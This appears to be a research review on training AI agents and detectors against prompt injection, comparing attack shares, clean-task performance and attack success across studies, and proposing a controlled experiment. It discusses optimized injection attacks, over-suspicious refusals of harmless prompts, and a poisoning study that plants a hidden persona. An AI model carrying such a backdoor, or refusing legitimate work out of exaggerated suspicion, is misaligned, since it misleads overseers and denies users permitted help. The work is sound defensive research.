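| Project and model | Unit | Attack share | What training rewards | Clean performance | ASR | Was the share varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
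| StruQ, Llama-7B | Single exchange | 50% planned, lower in practice | Answering the user | 67.2% → 67.6% | 97% → 58% | Mentioned, but no figures |
| SecAlign, Vicuna-7B | Preference pair | 100% | Answering the user instead of the attacker | 62.9% → 61.9% | 36% → 0% | No |
| SecAlign++, Gemma-4-12B | Preference pair | 100% | Answering the user instead of the attacker | 84.5% → 77.3% | 39.5% → 1.1% | No |
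| SR-Agent, Llama 3.1 8B | Tool output | 37.8% | The expert's action, with reasoning | 27.8% → 37.1% | 7.6% → 1.3% | No |
| SR-Agent, Qwen3-8B | Tool output | 37.8% | The expert's action, with reasoning | 60.8% → 51.6% | 17.0% → 1.1% | No |
| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B | Episode | 50% | Matching the original model's clean prediction | 84.5% → 83.5% | 39.5% → 1.0% | No |
| AdvSim2Real, Qwen3.5-4B | Task input | 75% requested | Completing the task, with partial credit for avoiding the attacker's action | 79.3% → 81.3% | Not measured | No |
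| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | Episode | 100% | Completing the task without a leak | 38% → 56% | 55% → 37% | 0% and 100% only |

The AdvSim2Real row covers only the rounds with attacks. The ARLAS row includes its imitation stage, which produced two-thirds of the gain on clean tasks. GPT-5.6 has no row because OpenAI does not publish its attack share.

Some models kept nearly all their clean performance at a planned share of 50%, and others did so when every training example contained an attack. A high attack share therefore doesn't necessarily make a model abandon many clean tasks. But the rows at 100% include a loss of seven points, so developers can't assume such training is harmless.

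Sorting the rows by attack share would not show what effect the share has. SR-Agent's 37.8% is a share of tool outputs, and the share of attacked episodes in the same dataset might be 73% to 91%. SR-Agent's two rows have the same share, but their results on clean tasks changed in opposite directions. SecAlign++ and RAISED start from the same Gemma model and differ by 6.2 points after training, but they use different training data and objectives as well as different shares.

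The attacks behind the ASR column range from handwritten text to wording that a program optimized against the defended model. StruQ's 58% is for an optimized attack, while handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The two SecAlign rows and the SR-Agent rows use fixed attacks. A lower ASR can therefore reflect an easier test rather than a safer model.

Researchers also tend to publish the settings that worked. If a share made a team's agent refuse ordinary tasks, the team would probably change the mix before training the final version and might never report the failed run. This selection may partly explain the small losses in most rows, so a developer who copied one of these shares with a different model and reward could see larger losses.

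ARLAS is the only project in the table with measured results at two shares. Clean completion differs by three points between its full method and task-only training, but these are the two extremes, so the results don't show whether clean performance falls steadily between them or drops only near 100%.

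## Experiments that vary the amount of benign or adversarial data

No published study appears to have trained the same agent at several attack shares and measured its false alarms at each, though the search of preprints was limited and could have missed one. The ARLAS comparison of 0% and 100% shares comes closest among agents. There is more evidence on simpler systems, namely detectors that label a text as an attack or benign and chat models that learn to refuse harmful requests. For both, researchers have added known amounts of benign or adversarial examples and counted the false alarms.

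### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Some detectors flag text because it contains a word such as "ignore" or "cancel". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in attacks. A detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 43% of them.

Li and Liu then tried to train this habit out of a detector of their own:

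1. They trained a first version on public collections of attacks and benign text.
2. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labeled as attacks. A single token can't be an injection, so all of these were mistakes.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around random combinations of those tokens.
4. They added the sentences to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch.

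The table shows how the result depended on the number of generated sentences.

| Generated sentences | NotInject sentences flagged | Other benign text flagged | Attacks caught | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% | 73.87% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% | 79.12% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 83.48% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% | 83.24% |

From 500 sentences upward, each increase reduced false alarms but let more attacks through. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the highest average accuracy. Its lead over 2,000 is only 0.24 points and depends on weighting NotInject, other benign text and attacks equally. A developer who cared most about catching attacks would have chosen 500. Li and Liu also seem to have chosen the number using the same test sets as their final results, so the average accuracy of 83.48% may be slightly too high.

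With the first 500 sentences, false alarms fell by 10 points and the detector caught more attacks, which doesn't fit the description of a trade-off. Moving a cutoff can't improve both, so unless the gain was luck, the sentences must have helped the detector tell attacks from harmless text.

The training data contains 15,666 injections among roughly 77,000 texts, so adding up to 2,000 benign sentences lowers the attack share only from 20.6% to about 20.1%. In the threshold model, with a separation of 2, that shift would change the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. The measured rate on NotInject fell by 28 percentage points, so the content of the added sentences probably caused nearly all of that drop.

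Adding attacks instead raised false alarms on NotInject. At an earlier stage, Li and Liu had added 435 injections in formats that were scarce in their data, such as emails and CSV files. The detector then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the NotInject sentences, up from 24.8%. The attack share again changed by only about half a percentage point. On other benign text, false alarms fell from 21.5% to 18.6%, so the increase was limited to certain content. Li and Liu report a single result for each setting, and the 11-point increase on NotInject amounts to 37 sentences, so some of it could be chance.

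When Li and Liu used the generated sentences to continue training the existing detector, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject, compared with 12.7% when they used the sentences to train a detector from scratch. Defensive training for agents nearly always starts from an existing model, so benign examples might have a weaker effect there too.

The test was also a fairly easy one for this method, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and NotInject from the same prompt. On hard negatives from a separate benchmark, PINT, the false alarm rate fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%. (A hard negative is a clean example that resembles an attack.)

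### Hard negatives from another source

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether the benefit of hard negatives carries over to text from other sources. They fine-tuned two detectors, built on the small language models DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, on about 27,000 texts, of which 53% were injections. They then repeated the training with 419 hard negatives added, which lowered the attack share to about 52%. They trained each version five times.

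Their test used 1,472 harmless prompts on topics such as security, system prompts and the behavior of AI models. The researchers wrote 600 under fixed guidelines and took the other 872 from public collections of chats and instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector wrongly flagged before and after the researchers added the hard negatives.

| Detector | Prompts written for the test | Prompts from public collections |
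|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that resembled them. On prompts from public collections, the change for DeBERTa-v3 was indistinguishable from zero. DistilBERT's false alarm rate fell by seven points, but results varied so much between training runs that Shire and Kim call the reduction suggestive rather than established.

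Adding more hard negatives of the same kind did not lower the false alarm rate on the public prompts. With 100, 200, 300 or 419 of them, the rate varied only as much as it normally does between training runs. These amounts cover a narrow range, since even 419 examples make up just 1.5% of the training data. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives from public collections, which might have closed the gap.

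Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. Before adding the hard negatives, the researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that gave at most 10% false alarms on the public prompts and an F1 score of at least 0.95. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.) No threshold met both targets. Among thresholds with a high enough F1, the lowest average false alarm rate for DeBERTa-v3 was 22.6%.

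This result suggests that changing the attack share alone may not fix over-suspicion. If lowering the share only shifts the point at which a model starts to distrust content, it will have the same limit. Lowering it could help more if it also changed what the model learns about the content, but the threshold sweep doesn't test this.

The mistakes were concentrated in text that contains instructions. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with explicitly phrased instructions, such as a request to play a character or run a script, and 24.7% of the others. This pattern is worrying for agents, which have to act on instructions in some of their tool outputs, although the instructions here came from users' prompts and not from tools.

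### A detector for email assistants

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) added hard negatives to the training data of a detector meant for assistants like the one in the inbox example. Its text classifier relies on how often words and pairs of words occur. After training on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest and on BIPIA's attacks, it wrongly flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding NotInject sentences to the training data reduced that to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730.

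According to its description, this classifier gives attacks and benign texts equal total weight during training, however many there are of each. If so, adding benign sentences left the weighted attack share at 50%, and a lower share can't explain the drop. The researchers also tune the threshold on validation data, so a different threshold may explain part of the drop. The main weakness is again that the training and test data are similar, because both sets of harmless sentences came from NotInject. *PIDS-Bench* gives good reason to doubt that 0.6% would hold for real email.

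A second comparison shows how a strict threshold can hide over-suspicion. Hashmi, Patel and Yin tested their full detection system at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms low.

| Training data | Held-out NotInject sentences flagged | Average F1 on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Without NotInject | 6 of 113 | 0.038 |
| With NotInject | 0 of 113 | 0.451 |

The two systems have similar false alarm rates, but the one without hard negatives was nearly useless as a detector, probably because it had to let most attacks through to keep its false alarms that low. The same could happen with an agent if a developer kept adjusting its training until benign utility looked acceptable. The problem would then show up as a higher attack success rate.

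### Safety data in chat models

A chat model is somewhat more like an agent than a classifier is, because it writes an answer instead of giving a verdict. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) varied the share of safety examples in a model's fine-tuning data and measured exaggerated refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar test on three newer models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on math problems mixed with different proportions of safety data. Safer models generally refused more of the prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but sound unsafe. The results depended heavily on the choice of safety dataset, so two training sets with the same proportion of safety data can produce quite different models. With the Aegis dataset, a small number of well-chosen examples reduced attack success considerably.

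*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a far larger change, from 100% adversarial prompts to 50%. One group of models trained only on adversarial prompts, which are written to elicit harmful content. A second group trained on the same prompts in the same order, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attacks.

| Test | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
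| Refusals of harmless prompts phrased like attacks | 74–84% → 30–51% | 90–94% → 52–72% |
| Refusals of plain harmless prompts | 32–36% → 14–17% | 44–55% → 14–19% |
| Attack success, trained on the hardest adversarial prompts | 2.1% → 5.1% | 1.1% → 3.4% |
| Attack success, trained on randomly chosen adversarial prompts | 3.1% → 7.9% | 0.9% → 6.8% |

At the lower share, there were fewer false alarms and more successful attacks, as the threshold model predicts. Both groups had exactly the same adversarial training, so the second group's weaker resistance can't come from seeing fewer attacks. Something about the added harmless prompts made these models more willing to comply, including when they shouldn't have.

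The share may not explain this difference, though, because the second group also had twice as many examples. The new ones were hard negatives, which can reduce false alarms even when the share stays almost the same. Adding the same number of plain harmless prompts instead would have helped distinguish the two explanations. After training on a one-to-one mix, the models still refused at least 30% of the attack-like prompts, so equal numbers do not always prevent over-suspicion.

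### What carries over to agents

Adding benign data simultaneously changes the attack share, the size of the training set and the content of its benign part. In *InjecGuard* and *PIDS-Bench*, the attack share changed by about one percentage point or less, so those experiments mostly measure the effect of the benign data's content. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, all three changed a great deal.

Adding clean data may strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than weaken it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment from a different field, in which researchers added clean examples to 600 poisoned ones meant to give a model a hidden persona. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the two models showed the persona in at most 8.3% of tests with a certain name. With 20,000, the rate rose to 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for the other, although the poisoned share had fallen below 3%.

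Adding clean examples also increased the number of training steps, so the researchers ran a control. They trained one of the models on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, keeping the total number of examples and steps the same as before, and the persona appeared only 7.7% of the time. Longer training alone therefore did not produce the effect. The kind of clean data also mattered. The persona almost never appeared when the clean examples were general instructions. These results concern poisoned training data rather than injections, and they don't imply that adding clean episodes would make an agent more suspicious. They do show that experiments that add "more clean data" can differ in training length and in the kind of data added.

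The content of training data probably matters for agents too. A detector learned to accept harmless sentences with suspicious words when its training data included such examples, and the guided episodes of Dhouib and colleagues rely on the same effect.

The *PIDS-Bench* result suggests that an agent trained on guidance written by one model may learn to trust only guidance in that style. This problem is not inevitable, since RAISED kept nearly all of Gemma's benign utility on AgentDyn, whose tasks come from other researchers. However, Gemma could already do most of those tasks before training, so RAISED only had to preserve that ability.

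Other findings transfer poorly to agents. A detector has to label every text, but an agent can often ignore a planted message without judging it. Benign text always trains a detector to accept such text, whereas a clean episode trains an agent to trust an instruction only when the task in that episode depends on it. Chat models trained on harmful requests also learn that refusing is correct, so the high refusal rates in *Self-Mined Hardness* are a poor guide to how an agent rewarded only for safe completion will behave.

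For these reasons, the amounts of data that worked for detectors can't be applied directly to agents. *InjecGuard* doesn't show that an agent needs 1,000 hard negatives, and *Self-Mined Hardness* doesn't show that half of an agent's training episodes should be clean.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with, say, 8,000 tool-use tasks and one stored injection for each. Every agent would train on all 8,000 tasks, with the same user requests and tools, and only the number of tasks with the injection inserted would differ. At a 25% share, 2,000 tasks would contain their injections. At 50%, the same 2,000 and another 2,000 would.

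The injections should come from a fixed set, with the same range of strengths at each attack share, because an attacker trained alongside the agent would produce different attacks at each share. The developer should still record the effective attack share, which will change during training.

Changing the share of attacked episodes also changes the total, the number of attacks, or both. In this design, a higher share means more attacked episodes and fewer clean ones. One extra run would help separate the effects. The agent with a 50% share could continue training at the same mix until it has seen 12,000 different episodes. It would then have seen 6,000 attacked episodes, as many as the agent trained at 75%, and 6,000 clean ones, as many as the agent trained at 25%. If its false alarm rate stays close to what it was after 8,000 episodes, the proportion probably matters more than either count.

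The second variable would be where legitimate instructions appear. In one version of the training set, half the tasks would depend on an instruction in a tool output. In the other, the user would give the same instruction in the request. The agent would need the same steps in both, so a difference in false alarms would come from where it had learned to take instructions from.

With shares of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, two versions of the tasks and five training runs for each combination, the experiment needs 60 agents. The agents at 0% serve as the control trained without injections. The main explanations for over-suspicion predict different results:

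| Explanation | Instructions only from the user | Half the tasks need an instruction from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The share shifts a cutoff | False alarms rise steadily with the share | False alarms rise steadily with the share |
| The agent learns to ignore all instructions in tool outputs | Many false alarms even at low shares | Few false alarms at any share |
| The agent needs enough clean practice | False alarms rise mainly at high shares | False alarms rise mainly at high shares |

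More than one of these explanations can be true, so a real result might combine the patterns. The prediction in the second row also assumes that the agent sees enough working attacks to learn the shortcut, which may not happen when only 10% of training episodes are attacked.

Clean episodes need to play the same role in training throughout the experiment. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained a comparison model with GRPO on data in which half the episodes contained injections. The clean half earned no reward and served only to limit how far the model drifted from its original behavior. This is a different treatment from training at the same 50% share with rewards for completing clean tasks. Repeating at least part of the experiment with a second training method would be worthwhile, because RAISED's loss penalizes over-suspicion at every share and could hide an effect that reinforcement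 learning would reveal.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a useful model for the test. It includes a control for each of roughly 1,000 prompts with conflicting instructions. Each control removes the conflict and leaves everything else unchanged, usually by replacing the attacker's text with something compatible. An agent test could similarly replace each injection with a legitimate instruction at the same place in the same tool output. The agent would also attempt each clean task with the instruction in the user's request, to show whether failures come from distrust or lack of skill. Some tasks should come from people or models that had no part in creating the training data. Otherwise, the test could overstate performance, as happened when detectors were tested on text resembling their own hard negatives.

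Existing benchmarks are too small to reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 10%. A developer would need about 430 clean tasks at each share of attacked episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and AgentDyn has 60. Variation between training runs also limits which differences an experiment can detect. RAISED's benign utility on AgentDyn had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs. With that much variation, five runs per share could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. DeBERTa-v3's false alarm rate on the public prompts in *PIDS-Bench* varied about twice as much, which would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 11 points.
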